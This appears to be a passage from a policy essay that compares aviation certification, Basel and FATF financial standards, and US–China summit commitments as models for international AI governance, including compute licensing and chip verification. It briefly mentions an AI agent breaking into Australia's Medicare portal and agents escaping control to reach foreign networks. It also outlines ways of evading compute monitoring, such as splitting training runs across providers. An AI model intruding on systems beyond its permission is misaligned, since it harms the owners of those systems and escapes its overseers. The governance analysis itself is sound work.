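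This is an impressive result for a regime with no power to punish. International auditors found a weakness, foreign governments restricted flights, and Thailand rebuilt its regulator. But Thailand depended heavily on foreign visitors and could not replace routes to Japan and South Korea with domestic ones.

Russia has been much less responsive. After Western sanctions in 2022 obliged foreign leasing companies to take back their aircraft, Russia added hundreds of them to its own register while they were still registered abroad, which the Convention forbids. ICAO's governing Council called on Russia to stop and asked the secretary general to report further violations to all members, according to the trade publication AINonline (2022). The FAA put Russia in Category 2, the EU added Russian airlines to its list, and ICAO's members voted Russia off the Council that October. Although closing foreign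 airspace can isolate a large country, it cannot make domestic flights safer, and Russia continued to fly the aircraft at home and to countries that would accept them.

### The 737 MAX

The regime's most serious recent failure began in the United States, whose regulator, the FAA, is the best known. American law allows the FAA to delegate checks to a manufacturer's employees, and Boeing staff did much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing first said MCAS could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. It raised this to 2.5 degrees after test flights, but important FAA officials did not learn of the change. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and Boeing persuaded the FAA to leave the software out of the pilots' manual.

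The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and regulators elsewhere accepted it, relying largely on the FAA's work. A 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading had triggered the plane's flight-control software.

China, which had more of these aircraft than any other country, grounded them on 11 March, the day after the second crash. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU followed on 12 March. The FAA said that day that it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, but grounded them on 13 March.

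ICAO's audits could not have prevented this. They examine a regulator's laws, staff and procedures, not its decision on a particular design, and the United States scored well above average. The Convention's test for recognising a certificate would not have helped either, because it compares one country's requirements with the international minimum. The written American requirements were strict enough, but Boeing and the FAA applied them badly.

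Mutual recognition spreads such a mistake around the world. It also gives more influence to the dominant manufacturer's home government, and that government has an economic interest in approving the manufacturer's products. Other regulators save money by relying on that government, and may gradually lose the expertise to question it. The problem would be worse in an AI regime, since most leading developers are American and already do most of their own testing.

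Foreign regulators could ground the 737 MAX quickly because two similar crashes in five months were enough to justify caution. Deciding when it was safe to fly again took much more expertise. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020. The EU, which has experienced engineers because it hosts Airbus, did its own review and followed in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. Relations between China and the United States were poor by then, so outsiders could not easily tell how much of the delay was due to safety.

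The groundings also affected fewer than 400 aircraft, and airlines had others to fly. A government that suspended recognition of a leading American AI model might have to cut off hospitals, banks and its own ministries from a service they use all day. That decision would be much easier if someone else offered a comparable model.

### Certifying countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes adapting the aviation system. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries, and each national regulator would deal with its own companies. Member states would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries, as under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement.

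The proposal suggests three kinds of national licence. One would cover models above a compute threshold, with 10^24 FLOP as an example. Another would cover the companies that train large models. The last would cover data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not serve unlicensed developers or projects. These two example thresholds fit together well. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, a data centre with 1,000 chips would need

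10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 29 days, to train a model at the threshold. The threshold is a tenth of the one in the EU's AI Act, so many more developers would need licences. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust it as algorithms improved.

The proposal's most useful addition to the aviation model is that a country would have to adopt the trade restrictions in its own law to gain certification. Governments often hesitate to punish a breach because each would prefer someone else to bear the cost. Under this rule, the restrictions would apply automatically unless governments agreed to block them. Trager and colleagues cite research that found treaties much more likely to achieve their aims if they include trade measures. They also admit that the arrangement could fall apart if a major market left.

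Aviation's audit results suggest that many countries would struggle to build a competent AI regulator. The proposed organisation would therefore monitor companies directly for governments that asked it to, but those governments would keep the power to punish the companies. Countries with leading laboratories could use their own inspectors, which would reduce the risk that a rival learned their companies' secrets.

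Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major players could start the scheme and use their trade policies to attract others. China might see this as another set of American export controls. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, calls for a framework centred on the United Nations and criticises technological blockades. One of the report's two leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also co-wrote the certification proposal, so the two approaches may be easier to combine than they look. Aviation combines a UN agency that sets standards and audits countries with national governments that restrict access to their airspace.

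Those governments mostly want the same thing, because none of them benefits from unsafe foreign aircraft. Trager and colleagues recognise that the major powers' interests diverge more on AI. They suggest reserving seats on the organisation's board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the nuclear agency does for those with the most advanced nuclear technology. That might persuade the United States and China to join, but it would also give the countries most in need of supervision a large say in how the organisation supervises them.

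### Accidents and standards

Aviation regulators had decades of evidence to work from. The Convention requires the state where a serious accident happens to hold an inquiry, admit observers from the state of registration, and send that state the findings. Engineers learned what makes aircraft fail from wreckage, flight recorders and tens of millions of flights a year. Even so, accident investigation has the lowest average score of the eight areas ICAO audits, at 56.05%.

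Governments have no similar duty to investigate AI incidents across borders. If they had, Australia would have led the inquiry into the OpenAI agent's breach of its Medicare portal, with American observers. Instead, Australia learned of the breach about three months later. An investigator would also need the agent's records, which may be held only by the company, whereas an aircraft's wreckage is usually in the country where it crashed.

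Aviation's standards also change slowly enough for manufacturers to plan around them. Under the Convention, a new airworthiness standard doesn't apply to an aircraft type if the manufacturer submits the prototype within three years of the standard's adoption. If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls sixfold a year, it falls 216-fold in those three years. Ho and colleagues warn that an international body would have difficulty setting standards that keep up with AI. Countries could agree fairly quickly on procedures, such as testing before release and protecting weights, but would find it harder to agree on which test results are acceptable, because AI has no equivalent of aviation's century of crash reports.

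### What counts as landing?

An aircraft must eventually land at an airport, where officials can read its registration and keep it on the ground. But people in one country can use an AI model hosted in another, with only text crossing the border. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export-control systems to need further development. Their import ban would have to specify which of several possible events counts as the equivalent of a landing.

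| How foreign AI arrives | Where a government could stop it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Online service | Payments, app stores, business contracts | Free use and foreign accounts |
| Model running in a local data centre | The data centre's owner | Small or private servers |
| Published weights | The website that hosts them | Copies that users already have |
| Goods or software made with AI | The importer's declaration | AI use that the maker does not disclose |
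| Agent acting over a network | The developer, through its home government | Intrusions that nobody notices or reports |

Sales to businesses are the most practical place to start. A bank or hospital has a contract, an auditor and a reason to obey the law, so a government could require it to use only models from certified countries. The EU's power to withdraw a model from its market works in a similar way. Individuals would be harder to control, but blocking payments and removing apps would probably discourage most of them.

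A local data centre is more like an airport, because inspectors can visit it. But the proposed licensing threshold of 1,000 chips would leave a large gap. If one copy of a model needs 30 chips, a data centre with 900 could run 30 copies without a licence. A government could lower the threshold, but it would then have to license many ordinary computing businesses.

The ban on goods whose supply chains include uncertified AI seems unworkable if it covers every use of that AI. A car carries no trace of the model that helped an engineer design its brakes, and a program looks much the same whether a certified or an uncertified model wrote it. Governments could enforce a narrower ban on products that contain an uncertified model or call on one while running, because inspectors could examine the software or monitor its network traffic.

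Developers would keep some dangerous models for internal use, so those models would never enter another country in any of these ways. National licensing would cover such a model during training, which the EU's market rules may not. But the proposal excludes AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Civil aviation rules exclude military aircraft too, which does less harm because a military aircraft has to enter foreign airspace to threaten anyone there and needs permission to do so. A military AI project could lose control of an agent, which could then reach foreign computers without anyone's permission.

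Article 8 of the Convention bars pilotless aircraft from flying over another country without that country's special authorisation. Governments also undertake to control such flights so that they do not endanger other aircraft. A similar article for AI agents would make the developer's home government responsible for keeping them out of foreign systems. It would not need to define a landing or a sale, and it would apply to models still in testing. The injured country would still have to discover the intrusion and trace it to a developer. If the home government then did nothing, the injured country could respond only by restricting AI services from the developer's country.

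## Banking and anti-money-laundering rules: standards without a treaty

Nuclear safeguards and civil aviation rest on treaties, but international finance relies heavily on standards that no treaty backs. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) are groups of officials with no legal power over any state, yet governments that belong to neither have rewritten their banking laws to match their recommendations. Ho and colleagues name FATF, along with the nuclear and aviation agencies, as a model for an international body that would set AI standards and perhaps monitor compliance.

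FATF and the Basel Committee have very different records in getting countries to follow their standards. FATF can pressure a small country into hiring prosecutors. After nine years, some of the Basel Committee's most important members still have not adopted rules that they helped to write.

### How much capital a bank needs

Central bankers from a group of rich countries set up the Basel Committee in 1974, after a failing German bank left banks abroad unpaid. Its members, who now come from 28 jurisdictions, agree on minimum standards, which each jurisdiction then writes into its own law. The best-known standard concerns capital, the money that shareholders lose before depositors lose anything. Regulators compare a bank's capital with its assets, after weighting each asset for risk.

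Take a bank with €3 billion of capital and €100 billion of assets, of which €50 billion is in government bonds, €30 billion in mortgages and €20 billion in company loans. If the risk weights are 0%, 30% and 100%,

capital ratio = 3 ÷ (50 × 0 + 30 × 0.3 + 20 × 1) = 3 ÷ 29 ≈ 10.3%.

The Basel III standards require banks to hold capital of the highest quality equal to at least 4.5% of their risk-weighted assets, plus a further 2.5% as a buffer. The largest banks must hold more.

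The ratio depends heavily on who chooses the weights, and large banks may estimate some of them with their own models. If this bank's model put the weight on company loans at 50%, the ratio would rise to 3 ÷ 19, or 15.8%, although the bank had raised no money and made no safer loans. The last part of Basel III, which the Committee agreed in December 2017, limits this gain by preventing a bank's models from bringing its weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard figure. This bank would therefore have to use €21 billion and report 14.3%. An AI regulator that lets developers design and run their own safety tests gives them a similar opportunity to improve their results without making their systems safer, and it has no standard figure with which to limit the gain.

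A good capital ratio doesn't guarantee that a bank is sound, either. Credit Suisse reported a ratio of 14.1% at the end of 2022 and needed a rescue the following March, after its customers lost confidence and withdrew their money.

### A bad grade and no penalty

The Committee's members assess one another's rules. A team compares a member's regulations with the Basel text and grades each component on a four-point scale from "compliant" to "non-compliant". National Law Review's *Basel Publishes Assessment Reports for the European Union and United States* (2014) describes the scale. The assessors look at written rules, not at how well supervisors apply them, so they could miss the kind of failure that allowed the Boeing 737 MAX to be certified.

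The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* graded the EU's compliance in December 2014, rating eight of the 14 components compliant and four largely compliant. The rules that let banks use their own credit-risk models were "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade. The remaining component, on the risk that the other party to a derivatives contract will default, got the lowest grade, mainly because the EU exempted many such contracts from a capital charge.

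The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* graded the EU "materially non-compliant" overall, meaning that it failed to satisfy key provisions. The United States was graded "largely compliant" on the same day, according to Central Banking's *Basel Committee*. No other jurisdiction reviewed by then had done as badly as the EU, according to *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*, published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel.

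The grade followed a preliminary report in 2012 that had found the EU's draft rules materially non-compliant in two respects and warned that European banks might gain an unfair advantage (Fox Business' *Basel slams EU implementation of bank capital rules*). But the Committee can only publish its findings. The EU kept the exemption for derivatives, and its banks did not lose access to New York and Tokyo.

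### Waiting for the United States

Members were supposed to apply the last part of Basel III from January 2022, but the Committee allowed another year because of the pandemic. The EU applied most of it in January 2025 but put off the rules on trading risk, eventually until January 2027. It is also phasing in the 72.5% limit, with relief for some loans into the 2030s. Britain postponed its start date several times, eventually to January 2027, and softened the package so much that its regulator expected big banks' capital requirements to rise by less than 1%. Both wanted to see what the United States would do.

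American regulators' 2023 proposal would have raised capital requirements at the affected banks by an estimated 16%, and a 2024 revision would have raised them by 9% at the very largest banks (EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026)). The banks campaigned hard against both. In March 2026 the regulators withdrew the 2023 proposal and issued three new ones (R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026)). These would cut requirements by about 5%, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.

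The new version of the US Basel III proposal did not include a date by which banks would have to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). On 1 December Michelle Bowman, who leads bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

When nobody enforces a standard, countries tend to adopt it only as fast as the slowest important member does, because each government fears burdening its own banks with rules that their foreign rivals don't face. AI developers already make the same argument about safety rules.

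The Committee agreed on its original capital standard of 1988 much faster, because the United States and Britain put pressure on the other members. In January 1987 the two countries agreed on a common standard and indicated that they might apply it to foreign banks in New York and London. Japanese and continental European banks needed access to those cities, and by December their governments had agreed to a joint text. Two governments that together had enough AI chips or customers could try the same approach, if they could first agree with each other.

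### How FATF evaluates a country

The G7 countries created FATF in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money, and its mandate later grew to include terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. It has about 40 members and 40 recommendations. Under these, governments should, among other things, make laundering a crime, require banks to identify their customers, and find out who really owns companies. More than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow the recommendations, most through regional bodies that work with FATF.

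*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, describes how FATF reviews a country. About five foreign experts in law, finance and policing study the country's documents and then visit for about ten working days. At least 27 weeks later, FATF's members discuss the report at a plenary meeting and make the final decision on it. The reviews that began in late 2025 put more weight on whether the system works in practice.

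China and the United States are both members of the Financial Action Task Force, and both have let in foreign assessors. That is encouraging for AI, but the assessors wanted to see laws and court statistics, and it would be much harder for a country to show a rival its frontier models.

FATF publishes two lists three times a year. The "grey" list is for countries that have serious weaknesses and have agreed to a plan to fix them. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 in June. The "black" list is for countries that FATF considers high-risk and insufficiently cooperative, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that FATF wants other governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but asks only for extra checks on business with Myanmar.

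### Why a listing hurts

A bank in Abidjan has no account at the US Federal Reserve, so it sends and receives dollars through an account at a larger bank that has one, called its correspondent. The correspondent may earn a few thousand dollars a year from the relationship, but it risks large penalties if it handles prohibited payments. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving dollars on behalf of customers in countries under American sanctions. When a client's country looks riskier, the correspondent has to ask more questions about each payment, and it may find it cheaper to close the account.

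FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2025) states that it does not call for extra checks on grey-listed countries and that banks should not cut off whole classes of customers. But the EU requires banks to apply extra checks to countries on its own high-risk list, which largely follows FATF's. Lagarda and Verastegui add that many banks build country ratings into their compliance software and update them when FATF publishes its lists. Tighter limits then take effect without anyone at the bank making a decision about the country.

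### How much money stops coming

The best-known estimate comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, by Kida and Paetzold (2021) of the International Monetary Fund. They collected quarterly figures for 89 countries, mostly emerging and developing, between 2000 and 2017. Because of gaps in the data, the main estimate covers 81 countries, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed at some point.

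Countries with weak institutions are more likely to be on the list and less likely to attract investors, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of listing. The researchers therefore started with 2,842 variables that might explain capital inflows, such as credit ratings and American interest rates. They used an algorithm called lasso to select the variables that predicted either inflows or a listing. They then used an ordinary regression to estimate how much lower inflows were around the time of a listing, controlling for those variables.

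Inflows were lower by 7.6% of GDP, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 10.5%. The data are quarterly, so for a country with a GDP of $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, inflows would be about $1.9 billion lower in a quarter. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans all fell. Little of the money seems to have moved to informal channels.

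There are reasons to doubt that the effect is this large. Only 0.7% of the observations came from listings. The estimate also covers three quarters on either side of the announcement, to allow for investors who react early or late. When Kida and Paetzold narrowed the window to one quarter on either side, the fall shrank to 4.8%. Either the narrow window misses some of the reaction or the wide one picks up other bad news.

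Lagarda and Verastegui used similar methods on 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had listed, with data up to 2024. They found that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, a sixth to a third of the earlier estimate. They also found a sudden drop of 1.2% to 1.4% at the moment of publication, which they regard as a lower limit because some investors leave during the evaluation. Countries that came off the list recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss, probably because banks are slower to reopen accounts than to close them.

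Older studies are also divided. One covering 38 tax havens found that listing had almost no effect on bank flows, while another, using records from the SWIFT payment network, found that listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments. The later study covers more listings, so its range seems more reliable. Even 1.3% of GDP, however, is large enough to worry a finance minister.

Fear of economic damage from greylisting may push governments to reform as much as the damage itself. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a study from La Trobe University in Australia, found that people who wanted reform had used talk of economic damage to push for it. In some countries, they included businesses and civil society groups pressing their own governments.

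### Monaco's two years on the list

Monaco shows how this pressure works. A European body that carries out evaluations alongside FATF published a critical report on Monaco in January 2023, and FATF put it on the grey list in June 2024. The EU added Monaco to its own list a year later, which legally required banks in neighbouring France to check customers from Monaco more closely.

By October 2025 Monaco had asked other countries more often to seize criminal assets, fully staffed the office that receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions, given prosecutors more resources and seized more property. FATF still wanted it to punish firms that broke the rules, speed up the reporting of suspicious transactions and impose penalties on launderers that would deter others.

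A year later, FATF had found the plan substantially complete, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026), and on 30 October 2026 it removed Monaco from the grey list. The title of Brodie's (2026) article, *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*, reflects the local mood.

Monaco was an especially easy case for FATF because it is a tiny state that lives off foreign wealth and can afford more prosecutors. But Côte d'Ivoire, which is far poorer, left the grey list the same day, after exactly two years (The Rio Times' *Ivory Coast Exits Money-Laundering Grey List* (2026)). Vietnam stayed on, with a warning about slow reform (The Star's *Vietnam remains on FATF 'grey list' of increased monitoring for financial crimes* (2026)). Iran and North Korea, which have little legitimate banking business left to lose, have been blacklisted for years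 and have not changed course.

### Paper compliance, poor countries and powerful members

The most serious criticism is that countries pass the laws but criminals keep laundering money. FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into law, up from 36% ten years before, but that many still struggled to act on them. The UN's drugs and crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money flowing through the financial system. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results show financial pressure on governments, not a reduction in money laundering. They also cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in superficial compliance while damaging their economies.

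A government that wanted to get off an AI list could likewise copy the EU's AI Act into its law in a few months without ever testing a model.

Much of the harm falls on poor countries. Syria was put on the grey list in 2010 and was still there in June 2026. FATF decided in 2014 that Syria had carried out its action plan, but could not send a team to confirm this because of the war. Research that Lagarda and Verastegui cite also links listing to cuts in foreign aid. Charities suffer when banks treat them as a risk, or when governments use the rules on terrorist financing to harass them. FATF rewrote its recommendation on charities in 2023 to discourage this, and now tells governments not to disrupt humanitarian aid or the money that migrants send home, though this may not reassure banks that fear fines. FATF has also changed its criteria so that it puts fewer of the poorest countries under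 review.

FATF is less likely to list powerful members. None of the 22 jurisdictions on the June 2026 list belongs to the G20, although Turkey and South Africa each spent more than two years on the list in the past. In 2016 FATF gave the United States the lowest possible rating for knowing who owns American companies, but never listed it. Congress then passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. Russia's membership has been suspended since 2023 because of its invasion of Ukraine, but it is on neither list.

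### Who could be the gatekeeper for AI?

FATF's lists work because almost every bank needs dollars and a few large banks control access to them. Computing power is the closest equivalent in AI, though it is not quite as hard to avoid. A few American companies own most of the world's supply and rent much of it out.

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud companies should have to know their customers, as banks do. As Ansari describes this kind of scheme, the provider would check who a large customer is, who ultimately owns it, who runs it and what it wants the chips for. The provider would also count each customer's chip-hours, which providers already record for billing, and issue a warning when the total reached set fractions of a legal threshold. It would do this without looking at the customer's data or code. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 30,000 chips about 96 days, or 69 million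 chip-hours, so a provider might issue a warning at half that, about 35 million.

The US government came close to requiring some of this with the 2023 executive order on AI, which called for American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Ansari takes the order as evidence that such duties are workable. That seems to overstate the case, since the Commerce Department had only proposed the detailed rule when President Trump revoked the order. The chip rule of November 2026 has revived part of the idea by requiring data centres to find out whether their large customers have Chinese owners.

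Chip sellers could check their customers too, but would make weaker gatekeepers.

| Gatekeeper | What it sees | How soon it can cut a customer off | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondent bank | Each payment, with sender and recipient | The same day | Cash, informal transfers, cryptocurrency |
| Cloud provider | The customer, the chips and the hours | The same day | What the model can do; chips the customer owns |
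| Chip seller | The buyer and the delivery address | At the next order | Resale and later users |

A customer who split that training run equally among five providers would use about 14 million chip-hours at each, well below the level that triggers the alarm. Banks face the same problem with customers who break up large deposits, and they report suspicious deposits to a government office that can combine reports from different banks. No such office exists for AI, and one that covered a single country would miss providers elsewhere.

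Customer checks also miss developers that train on their own chips, such as Google. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so these cloud companies would be policing firms whose success makes them money.

A cloud provider could also refuse a very large training job unless the customer showed a certificate of testing from a recognised regulator or evaluator, much as a bank requires certain documents before opening a company's account. That would tie access to chips to a safety standard. But providers might turn away whole countries to avoid checking customers individually, as banks have done. Researchers in Nairobi or Dhaka, who often have no local alternative, would lose more than a laboratory in California would.

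An AI grey list would most affect countries that host data centres but don't make the chips, such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. They need foreign hardware much as Monaco needs foreign banks, and a developer trying to escape stricter rules might well move there. The list would affect the United States far less, because its companies would be the gatekeepers, and also China, which is building its own chips.

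## A US–China agreement: what has been agreed and what could be verified

An AI grey list would put little pressure on the United States or China, so any safety rule that covers their developers needs the consent of both governments. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three summits in 2026. The clearest resulting commitments are to keep talking and to open a line for reporting incidents.

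### Three summits

American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two sides agreed to set shared guardrails for advanced models, according to MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026), which relied on its own sources.

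The United States made a more specific proposal on 20 September, when the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and suggested a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent said he wanted more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", according to *Bessent*, an Associated Press report (Sedensky, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks did not cover chip export controls. Leaving these out probably made the talks easier, but it also meant that Washington could not offer chips in return for a stricter commitment.

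After Xi arrived in Washington that week, the two governments published almost identical sentences about AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House version, which sets up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese version, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents alongside the American one, contains the same two commitments but uses the term AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

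Accounts of the third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, are harder to reconcile. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. The next day, Bessent described a narrower agreement that neither army should begin a major operation "without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. In Xinhua's Russian-language report on the meeting, Xi makes a broader appeal for the two countries to prevent AI risks together and keep AI under human control at all times. Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

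Reports of an agreement on guardrails deserve some scepticism. News outlets reported one in May and again in November, but at the September summit Trump said he was reluctant to add any guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Unless the governments publish a list of the guardrails, nobody else can tell whether a company has broken one.

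### What the published texts require

The September texts are announcements, so either government could abandon the dialogue without breaking a treaty. Outsiders can see whether officials meet, but they can learn much less about the incident channel. The American fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026), and it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

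Governments have quickly written better rules of this kind before. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency had adopted a convention on early notification. It requires a state whose nuclear accident could harm its neighbours to warn them at once and give the accident's time, place and nature. An AI version could list a few events, such as an agent breaking into a foreign network or a thief copying a frontier model's weights, and set a deadline in hours for reporting each.

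A crisis call also helps only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

Each government also has to learn of an incident before it can warn the other. If an OpenAI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's records, as one broke into Australia's Medicare portal, the US government would first have to hear about it from OpenAI. California's incident law probably would not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. For the channel to work, each country therefore needs a rule requiring developers to report such incidents to their own government.

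The military commitment is even vaguer. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the commitment will work. An officer who spends ten seconds approving an AI's list of targets is in some sense involved. Even if the governments defined "involved" and "major", a visiting inspector could learn little, because an army could demonstrate a weapon in one mode and use it in another. The promise may still influence each army's doctrine, and officers could cite it when objecting to an order.

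### Proposals for a pause or a cap

Campaigners have asked for far more than this. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, called on laboratories to pause training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. None of the leading companies paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

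A more detailed proposal came in November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Its draft treaty, for a coalition led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor smaller ones down to 10^22. Owners would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a cluster of 16 would need

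10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

or about five years, to reach the cap. An undeclared cluster could therefore not do much harm at today's efficiency. But the cap is a hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP in California's law, so it would stop almost all frontier development.

The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because those methods would let developers build dangerous models within the cap. This restriction is consistent with the cap's purpose, but a government would find it very hard to check compliance. A small team improving an algorithm needs much less equipment than the training run that will eventually use it, and nobody can track the ideas the team produces.

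A milder cap would allow training up to the current frontier and either forbid anything larger or require both governments to approve it. Inspectors would verify it with the same methods, since they would still have to establish how much computing went into each model.

### Counting chips and visiting data centres

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines what the two governments would have to do. Scher and Thiergart, both from the institute that drafted the treaty, assume that a whole state is trying to cheat, which is a much harder case than a smuggler or a careless company.

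Scher and Thiergart would begin with a register of chips. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because very few factories make advanced chips, a covert building may be hard to spot, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Inspectors would record each chip as it left the factory and then keep track of it. Owners would declare chips already in use, and inspectors would visit to count them and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if the host country let the inspectors in. Remote location checks would need fewer visits but better security on the chips.

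The register would have to be extremely accurate. The world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s in May 2026, so a hidden cluster of 10,000 would be one chip in 2,000. Ordinary wear is a bigger number than that. If owners everywhere scrapped chips at the rate of the American supercomputing centre that replaced 0.45% of its chips a year, they would throw away

20,000,000 × 0.0045 = 90,000 chips a year,

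nine times as many as the hidden cluster needs. Somebody would have to watch the old chips being destroyed.

China would also have to open its own chip factories to inspection. Huawei and SMIC now make a large share of China's new chips, and a register that covered only Nvidia's would miss them. Beijing treats their production capacity as sensitive, partly because American officials use such figures to decide on export controls. China might reasonably ask the United States to promise not to use the disclosed figures for that purpose.

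Inspectors could next rule out sites that cannot do large training runs, such as those without AI chips. Small sites with chips are harder to rule out. Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips might together train a large model, so inspectors may have to monitor quite small clusters.

One of their more practical ideas is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Within a group of, say, 128, the chips would exchange data at full speed, but the group's link to the outside would carry little more than text. Suppose that the link carries a million bytes a second, which is enough to send out 100,000 words or word fragments a second at a few bytes each. To train a model across many groups, each group would have to keep sending the others its corrections to the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one full set of corrections takes

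2 × 10^12 ÷ 10^6 = 2 × 10^6 seconds,

or 23 days to send, and ordinary training needs many thousands of such exchanges. The data centre could go on answering customers' questions but could hardly take part in a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cabling but none of the code.

The limit works less well than it would have a few years ago, because the newer stages of training, in which models write data and attempt practice problems, look the same to an inspector as answering customers. Developers can also compress the corrections or send them less often. The limit would make cheating much harder but not impossible.

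### Six ways to check what chips have done

A complete register shows where the chips are, but an inspector still has to find out what they were used for. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle detect a violation on its own. They divide the task into four parts: confirming that a model came from the training its developer declared, confirming the test results, accounting for all the work done in known data centres, and ruling out hidden ones.

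**Security features in the chip.** Many AI chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with software signed by an approved party. Some also have Confidential Computing, which shields a job's data from the machine's owner and can produce a signed statement of which program is running. A chip with both could keep a log of its work for later analysis, which would reveal more than any other method. But the log is reliable only if the chip is, and China would not trust Nvidia's chips to log its laboratories' work, nor would the United States trust Huawei's. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing scans of finished chips with their published designs, but engineers do not yet know how to do this at the necessary scale. Owners might also have to replace chips that are too easy to tamper with.

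A **network tap** is a device that sits outside the chips and copies the data passing between them. Both governments would vet it, and software would compare the copied data with the work the owner had declared. Taps could be added to existing chips, millions of which owners will keep for years. Scher and Thiergart also describe a stronger device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG). It is a secure processor that can save snapshots of a chip's memory and control which other chips that chip communicates with, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

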